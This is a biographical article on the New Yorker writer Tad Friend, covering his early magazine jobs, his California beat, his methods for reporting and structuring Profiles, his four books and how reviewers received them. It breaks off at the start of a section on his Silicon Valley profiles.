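# Tad Friend, New Yorker staff writer: career, books and writing on Silicon Valley and artificial intelligence

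## Who is Tad Friend, and how did he come to The New Yorker?

Tad Friend (Theodore Porter Friend, born September 25, 1962) is an American journalist and memoirist who has been a staff writer at *The New Yorker* since 1998. He writes the magazine's "Letter from California", which covers the state's politics, crime, film industry and technology companies. Much of his work consists of Profiles, long reported articles about one person and the world that person works in. His subjects in technology have included Elon Musk, the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He has also published a collection of articles, *Lost in Mongolia* (2001), and two family memoirs, *Cheerful Money* (2009) and *In the Early Times* (2022).

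### Education and early jobs

Friend grew up in Buffalo, New York, and in Swarthmore, Pennsylvania, where his father was president of Swarthmore College. He graduated from the Shipley School, which *Cheerful Money* describes as "a small prep school in Bryn Mawr". In the same passage, which BookPage ran with a review by Eliza Borné, his grandmother writes to congratulate him on his marks and credits them to his "marvelous background", listing four family surnames. Friend remembers scowling at the letter.

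He went on to Harvard, but there is little public record of his time there. Mediabistro's *Tad Friend on In-Depth Interviews, Drunk Celebrities, and World Domination*, an interview from the 2000s, describes him going to Harvard and then straight into a job, but gives no degree or year. In the accompanying questionnaire, Friend answered only "Some" under "Education". *Theodore P. Friend*, an author page at the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson, lists pieces about tuition of $13,000 a year, a redesign of *Harper's*, a Bob Fosse film and a campus visit by John Updike. These are very likely his, but only the name links them to him.

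Friend's first job was as a reporter at *The American Lawyer*, Steven Brill's magazine about the legal profession. He then moved to *Spy*, a satirical monthly that mocked New York's rich and famous. Two former *Time* writers, Kurt Andersen and Graydon Carter, had launched it in October 1986. Every Goddamn Day's *Manhattan Interlude #1* (2020) reproduces a May 1988 *Chicago Sun-Times* report by Neil Steinberg, who visited the office and talked to Friend, then twenty-five. Friend told him that *Spy* chose people with exaggerated reputations and avoided hatchet jobs: "We don't pick on Mother Teresa." He was also proud that the magazine would not "truckle to advertisers". It had just savaged the designer Ralph Lauren, whose advertising most magazines would have wanted to keep. Its circulation had grown from 25,000 to nearly 100,000. *Spy* also regularly ran a page of letters to the editor of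 *The New Yorker*, which printed no letters at the time.

Steinberg called Friend a staff writer at *Spy*, but Friend has since said that he was an editor, so he may have done both jobs. He worked closely with Susan Morrison, the executive editor, who would be important to him ten years later. For a long time he put a reference to *The Flintstones* in every story he wrote for the magazine, which he later couldn't explain, until Morrison noticed and made him stop.

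After *Spy* he spent some time at *Vogue* and was a contributing editor at *Esquire* and *Outside* and editor-at-large at *New York*. Hachette Book Group's *Tad Friend*, his publisher's biography, also lists travel stories from all seven continents. He wrote for *The New Yorker* only occasionally, with some Talk of the Town pieces, the short items near the front of the magazine, in his mid-twenties and a few more in the early 1990s.

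### The Shandling and Grey article

A lawsuit in the television business changed that. Garry Shandling co-created and starred in *The Larry Sanders Show*, an HBO comedy about a neurotic late-night host. Brad Grey, his manager for some 18 years, also produced the show. In January 1998 Shandling sued Grey for $100 million. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Bitter Shandling-Grey Break-Up Strikes a Nerve in Hollywood* (1998), he accused Grey of putting his own interests as a producer ahead of his client's and wanted a substantial share in the success of Brillstein-Grey, the company Grey had built with a partner. People close to Grey replied that Shandling had become abusive, erratic and envious. Grey later countersued.

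The case raised the question of whether managers should be able to produce their clients' shows, which licensed agents could not do. Critics in the business called this double-dipping. The case also forced people to pick sides. The publicist Dan Klores, who represented both men, dropped Shandling and released his letter doing so. Shandling's talent agency denied rumours that it would drop him too. E! Online's *Shandling and Grey Settle* reported that the two men settled before a trial could test the rules for managers.

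Friend described his own part on The Creative Nonfiction Podcast in 2022, though the machine transcript garbles most of the names. Morrison had by then moved to *The New Yorker*. Penguin Random House's *Susan Morrison* lists her as articles editor.

She asked him for about 2,000 words, "a little postcard from LA". He was a sensible choice because he had already spent time with both men, while they were still close, for an article on Shandling and his show. He dated that article to seven or eight years before the lawsuit, but the bibliography in EBSCO's *The Larry Sanders Show (TV series)* lists it in the July 1993 issue of *Esquire*, less than five years before. The error is small, though the rest of the story also depends on his memory of events from 24 years earlier.

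*The New York Times* was working on the same subject and already had Shandling's cooperation. That left Grey, who helped Friend because he wanted his side told first and in a large publication. Friend flew to Los Angeles on a Wednesday, thinking this could be his chance to break into the magazine, and filed on the Friday of the following week. His draft was about 8,000 words long and, by his own description, "totally unstructured, disorganized," but it had good material. The editors ran perhaps 6,000 words, three times what they had assigned, and rushed the piece into print ahead of the *Times*.

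The article came out in the issue of April 13, 1998. The Los Angeles Times' *The Last Word From ‘Larry’* (1998), which did not name the writer, called it a "damning story" that had helped drive Shandling into semi-hiding just as his series was ending. So Shandling, who had cooperated with the rival paper, came off badly, though neither account shows how far the access shaped the article.

Tina Brown, who had edited the magazine since 1992, offered Friend a contract. CBS News' *Tina Brown Quits 'New Yorker'* (1998) credits her with increasing its coverage of politics and popular culture. Friend explained that she loved to beat the competition and had formed a "mistaken idea that I knew about Hollywood". He said he knew "one and a half things" about two people there, and he did not go out of his way to correct her. Two people are a small part of Hollywood, but he was probably being too modest,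 given the *Esquire* article.

*Vanity Fair* was also interested in him, probably because of the same piece, and Friend thinks this helped *The New Yorker* decide. *Vanity Fair*'s editor was Carter, Friend's old boss at *Spy*, who had replaced Brown in 1992, as the Los Angeles Times' *Glitzy Tina Brown to Edit Venerable New Yorker* reported at the time. Friend did not say whether Carter himself approached him.

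Brown left about six weeks after the contract, by Friend's count. She resigned in July 1998 to start a media company with Miramax Films, and the following Monday the magazine named David Remnick as her successor. Remnick was 39 and had written more than a hundred pieces for the magazine, according to CBS News' *Remnick To Take 'New Yorker' Helm*. He and Friend first met when Friend was working on his second piece under the contract. Friend says they each looked at the other and wondered "who's this guy?" Friend was sure that Remnick would have preferred an open position to fill with a writer he had chosen himself, but he says "somehow it worked out."

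### The California beat

In 2002, according to Mediabistro, Remnick gave Friend the "Letter from California". Friend stayed in Brooklyn and flew out to report. The *San Francisco Chronicle* called him a "part-time Californian" in the headline of Sam Whiting's October 2005 profile.

Friend's beat is a place rather than a subject, which he told The Politic in *Interview with Tad Friend, Staff Writer for The New Yorker* "keeps everything fresh". He spent nine months making trips to San Quentin prison for an article about executions, and wrote a feature on why people in Los Angeles watch police chases on television. A film correspondent would have had trouble justifying either. He also wrote about Gavin Newsom, the California politician. Some readers of that piece admired a politician who let his insecurities show, while others thought a man in his position should have outgrown them. The heading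 did not confine Friend to California, and he has also written about a group of Las Vegas women who investigated whether the dentist they had all dated had killed his wife, and about a Nantucket sailing captain searching the sea for his son.

Friend's most influential California article is "Jumpers", from October 2003, about suicides at the Golden Gate Bridge. Longform's *Jumpers* describes its subject as the bridge's fatal allure and the reasons it had no barrier. After reading the article, the filmmaker Eric Steel moved from New York to San Francisco. *The Bridge* (Jones, 2009), an entry in a medical-humanities database at New York University, describes how Steel and a small crew filmed the bridge from dawn to dusk for a year, starting on New Year's Day 2004. The resulting documentary, also called *The Bridge*, includes footage of people's deaths, which Steel had set out to record. He also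 interviewed friends and relatives about the lives of those who died, and the San Francisco Bay Guardian asked him whether the families had known about the footage when he contacted them. The article was also the starting point for the band Sleater-Kinney's song "Jumpers".

Much of Friend's work was still about Hollywood, which he attributes partly to Brown's misunderstanding. In the September 23, 2002, issue, he profiled Bumble Ward, a publicist who spent her days steering what reporters wrote about her clients. The Laboratorium's *Spins and Pins* (2002), a blog post from that week, complained of "bloodlessness" in the profile and in another staff writer's piece beside it, given that both were about manipulating the press.

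A few years later, Friend profiled Dave Wirtschafter, president of the William Morris Agency. Wirtschafter spoke frankly about the box-office power of some of the agency's stars, and a couple of clients left, encouraged by rival agencies. Colleagues urged him to claim that Friend had misquoted him, but he stood by his words. Friend told Mediabistro that readers outside Los Angeles usually wanted Wirtschafter as their agent after reading the profile, while people in the industry could not believe that he had talked to a reporter at all. The journalist Vanessa Grigoriadis said that Hollywood sources were warier of her afterwards. Friend thought the fuss would pass, and he kept his access. He went on to profile the actors Anna Faris, Ben Stiller and Donald Glover, and Bryan Cranston as *Breaking Bad* was ending.

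Friend covers a wide range of subjects. According to a short Dartmouth biography, his work has been reprinted in the travel, sports and crime volumes of the *Best American* series and in *The Best Technology Writing*. In 2020 he won a James Beard award, one of the main American prizes for food writing, for "Value Meal", his 2019 article on the plant-based meat maker Impossible Foods. The James Beard Foundation's *The 2020 James Beard Media Award Winners* (2020) lists the article under Feature Reporting. More recently, as Beyond the Page's *Endangered Species* notes, Friend has written about a conservation group that infiltrates wildlife-trafficking rings to break them up.

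## How does he report and write a profile?

Friend has described his routine in three long interviews, with Mediabistro in about 2008, The Politic in about 2018 and The Creative Nonfiction Podcast in 2022. Nearly everything known about the routine comes from him, and he likes to make himself sound less competent than he is. The accounts mostly agree, although his articles seem to take longer in the later ones.

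### Finding a world and a person

Friend told Mediabistro that he had thought of about nine of his last ten long stories himself. He has to persuade the editors before he starts, but he prefers that to working on someone else's idea, which the reporting may not support.

He often begins with what he calls an "arena" before he has anyone in mind to represent it. In 2022, for example, he was working on an article about door-to-door salesmen. Selling had interested him for a while, and this looked like the hardest kind because the people who answer the door, unlike customers at a car dealership, aren't already looking to buy.

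He had also wanted for years to write about a Hollywood agent. He talked to many of them before he found an "anti-agent", who disliked behaving like a traditional one. He did not name the man on the podcast, but it was almost certainly Dave Wirtschafter of William Morris. Before the profile came out, LA Weekly described it as an article "on agents" and said that Wirtschafter hated pretence and rarely talked to the press. Friend reasons that profiling an unconventional person who is very good at a job lets a writer cover its ordinary practitioners too, because the differences between them show what the job consists of.

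Friend compares his favourite kind of story to "Russian nesting dolls". The smallest doll is a person, the next is the person's activity, and the largest is the culture around it. In his profile of Marc Andreessen, the three were Andreessen, venture capital and Silicon Valley. The drawback is that Friend has to learn about all of these worlds. In his first week on that story he could not follow the acronyms and jargon, so he asked people to slow down and promised to be smarter the next time they spoke. Friend prefers to write about outsiders but does not always do so, as Andreessen was not on the edge of venture capital.

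Friend has also noticed that many of his best pieces are about people who feel like failures however successful they are, though he says he never intended this. He thinks that driven people, unlike hacks, are not satisfied with their work. His example is Donald Glover, the actor, musician and creator of the television comedy *Atlanta*, whom he profiled in 2018. Friend doubts that Glover would call himself a failure, but thinks Glover never feels he has got something quite right.

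The profile gives mixed support for this. Ambrosia for Heads' *Donald Glover Reveals How He's Hacked The Real Life Matrix* quotes Glover telling Friend that much of *Atlanta*'s second season was meant to prove he had deserved his Emmys. That shows he worried about other people's doubts, but not necessarily that he shared them. The Nation's *The Honesty of "Atlanta"* describes Glover in the profile as self-assured, comparing himself to Jesus and saying he had been "chosen". The Ringer (2018) called the piece "stupendously prickly" and noted Glover's growing wish to burn his bridges. Glover was clearly restless, but the sense of failure may be partly Friend's interpretation.

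### Reporting

To get access in Hollywood, Friend has to go through publicists who may take weeks to reply. He contrasts this with Lillian Ross, who reported for *The New Yorker* on John Huston's making of *The Red Badge of Courage* around 1950. As he understands it, people found her attention flattering because nobody had reported on a film that way before.

Friend warns the people he profiles that he will be around a lot. Actors who expect a single 45-minute coffee sometimes ask him why he is still there. He also tells people at the start that the arrangement is "a mutual act of trust", in which they trust him to be accurate and he trusts them to be open about who they are. He thinks he is probably giving up more time than they are, since they mostly carry on with their work while he learns about it. He says little and asks questions that show he was listening, because people like being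 taken seriously, but he doesn't think of himself as actively winning them over.

For a long piece, Friend has 60 to 100 conversations, many of them only for background. In about 2008 he said that a story could take two to three months. Ten years later he said that a really long one took four or five months of reporting. On a trip to California he works about ten hours a day, either with his subject or driving to interviews. He carries a recorder but mostly takes notes, taping only meetings, people he will see just once or twice, and people with an unusual way of talking.

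Friend's interviews with his main subject change about halfway through, at what he calls the "pivot point". Until then, the subject gives him an authorised version, rather like a résumé. Meanwhile, Friend collects stories from other people, who don't always know what they aren't supposed to tell him. When he brings these stories back, the subject, who had wanted to tell him very little, realises how much Friend knows. The subject then wants him to know everything, and begins to explain the background so that Friend will understand why things happened as they did. The many secondary interviews are therefore useful even when Friend quotes none of them.

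This doesn't work on everyone. Prison officers at San Quentin, whose training discourages them from revealing anything personal, took hours to say much beyond their name and cell block. Michael Ovitz, a powerful former agent whom Friend interviewed for the Wirtschafter profile, offered to talk off the record, just to make Friend "smarter". Friend says that such offers often come from people who want to find out what a reporter knows and steer him. Friend needed at least four more conversations to get certain remarks on the record, and Ovitz would then call from a ski slope to try to take them off again.

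Friend ends each interview by asking whom else he should talk to. He stops when people keep naming those he has already met, or when he feels that ten more interviews would only repeat what he has heard. He has estimated that he could write a profile about three-quarters as good after two weeks, though in 2022 he said 60 to 70 per cent after two or three weeks. Much of what he uses comes from the beginning and end of the reporting, but he can't skip the middle, because that is when people send him to the sources he meets at the end. The extra months mainly give him confidence that he knows what he is talking about. He admits the confidence may be misplaced, and that he may just be neurotic.

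### Sorting and drafting

When he finishes reporting, Friend writes a short reminder, a sentence or less, for every fact, scene and quotation he wants to include. A long piece may have 1,500 of these. He sorts them by topic into 90 to 100 groups, which he calls boxcars. For the Impossible Foods article, the topics included methane, cows, flavour science and the failures of earlier vegetarian burgers. He then arranges the boxcars into a train, which serves as his outline, often moving some of the contents from one boxcar to another.

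Friend abandons the outline almost at once, by the end of the second paragraph according to the podcast and after about a dozen according to Mediabistro, because he always finds something he can't wait to tell. But he needs the reassurance of an outline before he can begin. His first draft is very rough, full of misplaced scenes and notes to himself to write more later. He then moves almost every paragraph and sentence. The writing takes four to six weeks, and about half of the 1,500 items survive. Before his editors see the draft, his wife, the food writer Amanda Hesser, reads it and tells him what she can't follow and what he could cut.

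Several years before ChatGPT, he joked to The Politic that he was looking forward to an A.I. that could write a bad version of a story for him to fix. It would also sort his material, keeping the 85 good items and throwing out the 500 bad ones. These are the parts of the work he finds most laborious. But he said on the podcast that he doesn't really know what he thinks about a topic until he starts writing. If he works out his view by writing the bad draft, an A.I. that wrote it for him would save him time but might leave him with less to say.

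Friend considers structure the hardest part of the job. He learned to write sentences and paragraphs fairly young, but structure still baffles him. For a long time he thought one pattern should suit every story, but he has given up on that idea. He does have some habits, which two of his articles illustrate.

### Impossible Foods and Gavin Newsom

Friend's 2019 article on Impossible Foods needed a lot of science, because the company's founder was a lifelong scientist whose reasons for starting it make little sense without an explanation of methane, deforestation and global warming. Friend thought that paragraph after paragraph of such facts would make readers throw the magazine across the room, so he put the facts inside scenes. When several people are talking about methane, for example, he adds that it is 25 times as powerful a greenhouse gas as carbon dioxide. By then the reader wants to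 know this, because it explains why someone in the scene is so angry.

Friend opens the article with the cow's brown eyes and the small children who love its moo, then says that most people like cows "even better dead". He goes on to the three hamburgers that Americans eat each week and to the Green New Deal, a climate plan that progressive Democrats had proposed that year, without mentioning any chemistry. Organikos' *Impossible This & That* (2019) quotes this opening. The blogger had already cut down on meat by at least 70 per cent and thanked Friend for the encouragement.

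Friend also tries to move the second section of an article as far as he can from the first. For example, after meeting some people who make plant-based meat, readers learn that the story is also about the destruction of the Earth, while still wondering what will happen to those people. This creates some suspense, but he thinks it works only if the move has a clear purpose. If the third section is then set on Pluto, he said, readers will be lost.

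Friend thinks a story should raise a question without stating it, so that attentive readers notice it and try to answer it themselves. This was the main device in his profile of Gavin Newsom, who had run for governor of California promising voters "the next head of the resistance", as The Dispatch's *Gavin Newsom’s Pivot to Nowhere* recalls. Friend's question was whether Newsom was just another politician or a human being who might be something different.

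In Friend's profile of Newsom, Newsom joked that Friend would draw a cute inference from the Tesla in his driveway. Friend saw three Teslas there, and said so in the next sentence. The exchange shows both Newsom's money and his anxiety about how it looks. Friend thought Newsom was trying to head off a description of himself as a rich man who spent time with "tech bros". Friend might have left out a single car, but he thought three were fair to mention. He said he would have respected a request to leave out something private about Newsom's child.

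Friend cut another scene, in which Newsom met leaders of the N.A.A.C.P., the civil rights organisation, in Sacramento. He liked the scene and had expected to keep it. It would have suited an article about California's many constituencies, but it interrupted this one.

Friend wanted readers to see Newsom as wrestling with himself, as everyone does and as a politician should. He disagreed with readers who were put off by Newsom's insecurities, but said their reaction showed why politicians reveal so little.

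### The writer on the page

Friend is harsh about his early work, which he told The Politic had an "unspoken snideness or distance". He was insecure, and he used what he noticed about people to keep them away from him. On the podcast he said that he had wanted readers to pay attention to him and admire his vocabulary, more than to look at his subject. When he reread the foreword to his 2001 collection, he thought it would have been funnier if he had tried less hard. He credits therapy and psychoanalysis with making him a better writer and more sympathetic to the people he observes. He still has habits to watch. Hesser once pointed out that the third paragraph of his *New Yorker* pieces always ended with a dry joke.

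In the ten years or so before the Politic interview, Friend became more comfortable appearing in his articles, having decided that the objective stance was largely false. But he dislikes writing in which everything is about the writer. He aims for something in between, where he asks a question or admits to a feeling that the reader might share at that moment. This requires him to guess what most people would feel, and he says he often has no idea.

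### Fairness and access

Friend follows a rule of "no surprises" before publication. If someone has told him something damaging about his subject, he asks the subject about it, both to get a response and to make clear that it will be in the piece. The magazine's fact-checkers then go over everything again. He says a common complaint after publication is known at *The New Yorker* as "source remorse", when people admit that they said something but had not fully realised it would appear in print. He distinguishes this from complaints about real mistakes, such as the times when he was younger and failed to call a person he should have called. He thinks the magazine should print a letter from anyone with that kind of grievance.

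Friend's long access to Wirtschafter probably made him franker than a short interview would have, and it did not make the profile soft. According to the Los Angeles Times' *This Is Why Candor Is Rare in Hollywood*, Friend first approached him nearly two years before publication and spent more than two weeks in the agency's offices. In the resulting 11,000-word article, Wirtschafter said that Sarah Michelle Gellar had been "nothing at all" before the horror film *The Grudge*, and called the singer Alicia Keys his favourite client. The two clients who left were Gellar and Halle Berry, whose career the article said needed "burnishing". Wirtschafter apologised to his colleagues by e-mail for any hurt, saying that his personal reasons for taking part had become blurred with his professional life.

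Friend's 2009 profile of Nikki Finke, the founder of the website Deadline Hollywood Daily, drew the opposite criticism. Roderick (2009), in *New Yorker and Nikki Finke*, said that Friend had quoted both her admirers and her critics, but that none of it reached "the gotcha level". Her rivals were disappointed. In a reply quoted by Jewish Journal, Finke called Friend "easy to manipulate" and said that she and others had got a lot of negative material taken out. This is weak evidence, because she was boasting and also called the article "only occasionally true". But under the no-surprises rule, subjects learn about the damaging parts of a piece while there is still time to argue about them, which a determined subject could exploit.

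Patrick Radden Keefe, another *New Yorker* writer, thinks access is overrated. According to Mediaite's *The New Yorker’s Patrick Radden Keefe on Covering Trump’s Second Term*, he often writes "write-arounds", deeply reported profiles of people who declined to be interviewed, such as the television producer Mark Burnett. This method keeps a writer from growing fond of a subject over months in his company, but it also rules out the first-hand detail that Friend's articles depend on, such as the number of cars in a subject's driveway.

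Friend knows that sympathy is a risk. He says that writers have to pull back when they start writing, and that a story its subject loves may not be "quite removed enough". But he also chooses people who interest him, and said of Newsom, "You know, I like Gavin." He told Mediabistro that he was not friends with anyone he had profiled, though he had stayed in touch with some of them, less often with those who thought the story was not entirely positive.

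## What are his books about, and how were they received?

Friend has published four books since 2001, all while working for *The New Yorker*. One collects his magazine articles, one is a short e-book about asteroids, and the other two are memoirs, which drew most of the reviews.

### *Lost in Mongolia* (2001)

*Lost in Mongolia: Travels in Hollywood and Other Foreign Lands*, a 352-page Random House paperback, collects Friend's articles from *The New Yorker*, *Esquire* and *Outside*. The Hollywood pieces include articles on the life and death of the actor River Phoenix, the theft of film ideas and a battle over a sitcom's laugh track. In the travel pieces, Friend follows the Marcos family in the Philippines, digs up buried treasure in Sun Valley and gets lost with reindeer herders in Mongolia. The essays on American culture include "White Trash Nation", "In Praise of Middlebrow" and a short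 one about a girlfriend who steals your favourite shirt.

In one piece, Friend explains why celebrity profiles are always dreadful. He later wrote many himself, usually staying with his subjects for weeks, perhaps partly to avoid writing dreadful ones.

Penguin Random House prints praise for the book from Kurt Andersen of *Spy* and from the comedian Steve Martin, who called Friend "the finest writer who has never done stand-up comedy". Friend later told The Creative Nonfiction Podcast that the foreword strained for laughs in a way that seemed "insecure to me and needy", like a performer offering another joke in case you hadn't liked the last one. He was glad that few people knew the book, and said that in twenty years he might feel the same about his current writing.

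### *Cheerful Money* (2009)

*Cheerful Money: Me, My Family, and the Last Days of Wasp Splendor*, published by Little, Brown, grew out of his family's upset over a 2006 *New Yorker* article he wrote about his late mother. According to Publishers Weekly, his father called him "a prisoner of Freudianism" for dwelling on emotional distance. KALW's *Rich Insight Into Wasp Culture In 'Cheerful Money'* (2009), an NPR review by Heller McAlpin, quotes Friend as saying that the family's reaction slowed the book "yet clarified its true subject".

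The title refers to a glass jar into which Friend's parents dropped 25 cents whenever one of their three children stayed cheerful under duress or helped without being asked.

The sociologist E. Digby Baltzell popularised the word "Wasp" in a 1964 book, and Friend remarks that the class got its lasting name just as it was about to stop mattering. He defines it less by skin colour and religion than by "a set of traditions and expectations, cast of mind", but much of the story is about money. Silvester (2010), in a *Spear's* review titled *Cheerful Money*, recounts that the family had long produced judges, ministers and senators but became very rich only around 1900. Steel, coal and banking then made the Friends a fortune estimated at $350 million in modern money, and one ancestor employed 18 servants. By the time of the book, the Pittsburgh mansion and the Vermont farm had gone, and the family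 was renting out its remaining summer house, on Long Island, to cover the expenses.

Borné (2009), in *Secrets from the upper crust*, notes that Friend expects his own children not to be Wasps, because there will be no family money left. This fits poorly with his definition of being a Wasp as a cast of mind, since it implies that being one also depends on money.

The manners Friend describes mostly serve to conceal need. A Wasp may complain about the price of a new roof or heating oil, but may not discuss luxuries and must never mention income. Visible effort is bad form because it suggests that you haven't always been at the top. People talk of "refreshing" or "repairing" the drink they are holding, never of having another. Friend also uses himself as an example. At dinner with friends he used to pay only for the dishes he had ordered, and a woman he knew in his early twenties replaced her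 mattress and headboard after he remarked on her "game-show bed".

Friend's main claim in *Cheerful Money* is about reticence. In a passage quoted by the Los Angeles Times, he writes that he is a Wasp "most of all" because he felt disconnected from his parents, as they had from theirs. He hid this so well that hardly anyone could tell he was in trouble. He eventually spent his inheritance "and then some" on 13 years of psychoanalysis.

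Friend dates the collapse of Wasp culture to the mid-1960s, when the fortunes that had held its social circles together were dwindling. The Week found his explanation convincing in its review of *Cheerful Money*. The culture survives largely as a style, which Martha Stewart, a Polish Catholic, and Ralph Lauren, the son of Russian Jewish immigrants, have sold to everyone else. One of Friend's cousins suggested that an honest Lauren shop window would contain beakers of lithium and patients in white gowns.

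*The Washington Post*, the *Chicago Tribune*, the *San Francisco Chronicle* and NPR chose *Cheerful Money* as one of the best books of the year. The novelist Jonathan Dee (2010), writing in *A Year in Reading*, was especially enthusiastic. He admitted that squandered fortunes and twee nicknames are hard to take seriously, but thought this made Friend's achievement more impressive. McAlpin credited both Friend's reporting skills and the psychoanalysis.

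Some reviewers had reservations about the mixture. The Los Angeles Times admired Friend's style and eye for detail but found the recollections "occasionally wearying". Michael Rymer, in a review he also posted on Goodreads, thought the book could have been three good short books: a family history, a study of Wasp culture and a memoir of Friend's life.

The harshest review of *Cheerful Money* came from Madeleine Johnson, a columnist who had lived in Italy for almost thirty years. She called it an "appalling little book" by a man who thought ordinary experiences were special because they were his. Her more substantial objections were that Friend assumed anything that happened in his family must be a Wasp trait because the family was Wasp, and that he mistook a discreet way of expressing emotion for a lack of it.

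Her first objection is a good one, at least against his main claim. People from all backgrounds have felt disconnected from their parents, and the example of Friend's own family doesn't show that Wasps feel it more. His aphorisms aren't evidence for it either, though "Wasps name their dogs after liquor and their cars after dogs" is a good joke. Friend nearly conceded her second objection in his next memoir.

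### *Planet Killers* (2011)

In between, Friend wrote *Planet Killers*, a 99-cent e-book on asteroids, for Byliner, a digital publisher of nonfiction too long for most magazines but too short for a printed book. It opens in Mexico's Yucatán Peninsula, where Friend had once stayed up for the sunrise on a New Year's Day, then goes back 65 million years to the asteroid that struck just offshore and killed off the dinosaurs.

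The danger comes from near-Earth objects, asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to the Earth's. Bookmate's *Planet Killers* says that NASA was tracking thousands of them, and that a single one could destroy a city or a continent. Large impacts are so rare that governments can easily ignore them. This worried Friend's main character, Rusty Schweickart, a former fighter pilot who flew on an Apollo mission. During a spacewalk, Schweickart was struck by how fragile the Earth looked, and he later campaigned for planetary defence, the effort to find dangerous asteroids and deflect them. Friend combines Schweickart's story with an account of a two-day meeting of a NASA advisory committee.

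Friend describes two main ways to deflect an asteroid without nuclear weapons. A kinetic impactor is a spacecraft that crashes into the asteroid and changes its speed. A gravity tractor is a spacecraft that stays close to the asteroid for a long time, so that its own slight gravity pulls the asteroid off course.

Both methods depend on early warning, because a small push needs years to add up. If a spacecraft changes an asteroid's speed by one centimetre per second, the asteroid will be about 3,000 kilometres from its expected position after ten years, ignoring the further effects of its orbit. After twenty years it will be about 6,300 kilometres away, roughly the Earth's radius. With only a month's notice, the same push would move it 26 kilometres. The committee therefore wanted to spend $3 billion over ten years on a space telescope to look for threatening asteroids and on trials of the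 most promising non-nuclear methods.

Tom Levenson, who taught science writing at MIT, reviewed *Planet Killers* under the title "Doomsday Deflected" for Download the Universe, a site about science e-books (Zimmer, *Catching up with Download the Universe*). He liked the account of Schweickart's conversion but thought that the science was thin and too little happened, with nobody facing a serious obstacle and the committee's plan coming as an anticlimax. To him it read like a magazine article inflated into a book. The problem was the subject more than the length, because a committee meeting gives a writer less material than a talkative Hollywood agent does. The book runs to only about 35 printed pages, probably not much more than Friend's 11,000-word profile of the agent Dave Wirtschafter.

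The plan has held up well. In 2022 NASA tested a kinetic impactor by crashing its DART spacecraft into the asteroid Dimorphos. According to Scientific American, the agency's NEO Surveyor telescope, due for launch in 2027, should find most of the undiscovered near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across, which are big enough to destroy a city. Washingtonian's *Inside NASA's Mission to Defend Earth From Deadly Asteroids* (2025) describes the work of NASA's Planetary Defense Coordination Office, which relies on astronomers around the world to spot asteroids and work out where they might hit.

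### *In the Early Times* (2022)

Friend's second memoir, *In the Early Times: A Life Reframed*, published by Crown, is about his father, Theodore Wood Friend III, whom the family called Day. Day was a college president and prize-winning historian who had written about Wasps long before his son did. The Swarthmorean's *Dorie Friend, College's 11th President, Dies at 89* (2020) mentions his 1986 novel, *Family Laundry*, about the intentions and failures of an upper-middle-class Anglo-Saxon family.

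Friend finished one version of the memoir before his father died in 2020. As his father's literary executor, he then read the journals, letters and private files, and rewrote the book. The papers revealed that his father had been unfaithful to his mother. Friend's wife then discovered that Friend had been unfaithful to her over many years, and he had to rewrite the book again. He said on the podcast that he would gladly have pulped it if she hadn't wanted him to tell the story. They decided together to go ahead.

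The affairs matter to the book because of the secrecy they involved. Friend had set out to be warmer and more open than his father and believed he had succeeded, but he found that both of them had kept a large part of themselves hidden. In *The Hardest Thing About A Father's Legacy*, an interview with Croatto, he explains that he feared his wife would realise "she'd made a mistake" if she really knew him. The book is also about what he might be passing on to his twins. He told Croatto that he did not mean it as advice to other parents, and that he now thought he was probably wrong about most things.

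Friend had thought his father was logical and mildly disapproving, but his father's papers showed that he was "emotional and trembling" at all times. "Starved of affection," his father had written, "I grew hungry for honor." He had also kept files of all Friend's articles. This matches what Johnson had said about discreet people, and it means Friend had probably misjudged at least one of the main characters in *Cheerful Money*.

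Most reviewers admired the new book. Publishers Weekly's *In the Early Times* (2022) calls it "luminous", and Air Mail's *In The Early Times* says Friend's best subject "by far" is himself and his family. Baker (2022), in *New Nonfiction Book Review of In the Early Times*, a bookseller's column, says she began copying out the best lines but gave up because there were too many. The endorsements on Penguin Random House's *In the Early Times* are just as warm, but three of the five endorsers, William Finnegan, Jia Tolentino and David Grann, are Friend's colleagues at *The New Yorker*.

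Kirkus Reviews (2022) found the book mostly engaging but "at times" self-serving, despite Friend's efforts to be candid. Confessional writers can hardly avoid that charge, since they choose what to confess and how much remorse to show. Friend calls his wife the hero of the story, and she agreed to its publication, but readers still get only his account of the marriage.

### Reporting on his own family

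In *Cheerful Money*, Friend writes about his relatives much as he writes about the people in his Profiles, using them to describe the world they belong to. This makes the book funny and broadens its subject, but it also leads to the generalising that Johnson disliked. *In the Early Times* contains much less about Wasps. It follows Friend's attempt to understand one man, which leads him to investigate himself.

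Friend began with an interview, which he describes in *It felt like our last chance to understand him*, an extract from the memoir. One afternoon in August 2018, he and his sister, Timmie, questioned their father about his life. They started gently, with his childhood, which Friend thinks was a mistake because his father had hated being a child. When they asked how his parents would have described him, he said as a baby, and then as a boy. He turned his reading lamp so that the bulb shone at them. When Timmie asked what he wished he had spent less time doing, he said, "Answering questionnaires."

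If his father had been a magazine subject, Friend would have gone back to him later with other people's stories. But the best material was in his father's papers, which Friend read only when his father could no longer explain anything. Some of it had been available to him for years in the long letters his father used to send. They were full of academic detail about people and places Friend didn't know, and he had stopped reading them. When he went back to them, he found that some were personal and meant for him.

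The people in the book also had very different opportunities to object to it. Friend's wife could have stopped publication, a power he does not give the people he profiles. His father, who had complained about the 2006 article, could not respond to the book, although he had chosen to leave his son the papers. Friend guessed that his father might have loved the book "in about 10 years".

After Friend had finished *In the Early Times*, an old friend of his parents sent him letters each of them had written to her. In his father's letters, Friend found a "puppy-like joy" in writing that he had never seen before, and he changed his mind about his father again.

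## What has he written about Silicon Valley and artificial intelligence?

Friend was already writing about technology when *Cheerful Money* came out. He profiled Elon Musk in August 2009. Edge's *LETTER FROM CALIFORNIA* links to an article by Friend in the August 24 issue, which is almost certainly this profile. Musk's electric-car company, Tesla, was then small and sold only one model, a sports car. Musk was later involved in two of Friend's other subjects, as a co-founder of OpenAI with Sam Altman and as one of the billionaires funding longevity research.

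### Marc Andreessen

Friend's profile of Marc Andreessen, "Tomorrow's Advance Man", appeared in The New Yorker's May 18, 2015 issue, according to Global Nerdy (2015). Andreessen had co-founded Netscape, whose web browser helped set off the internet boom of the 1990s. By then he was a venture capitalist, investing other people's money in start-ups through his firm, Andreessen Horowitz.

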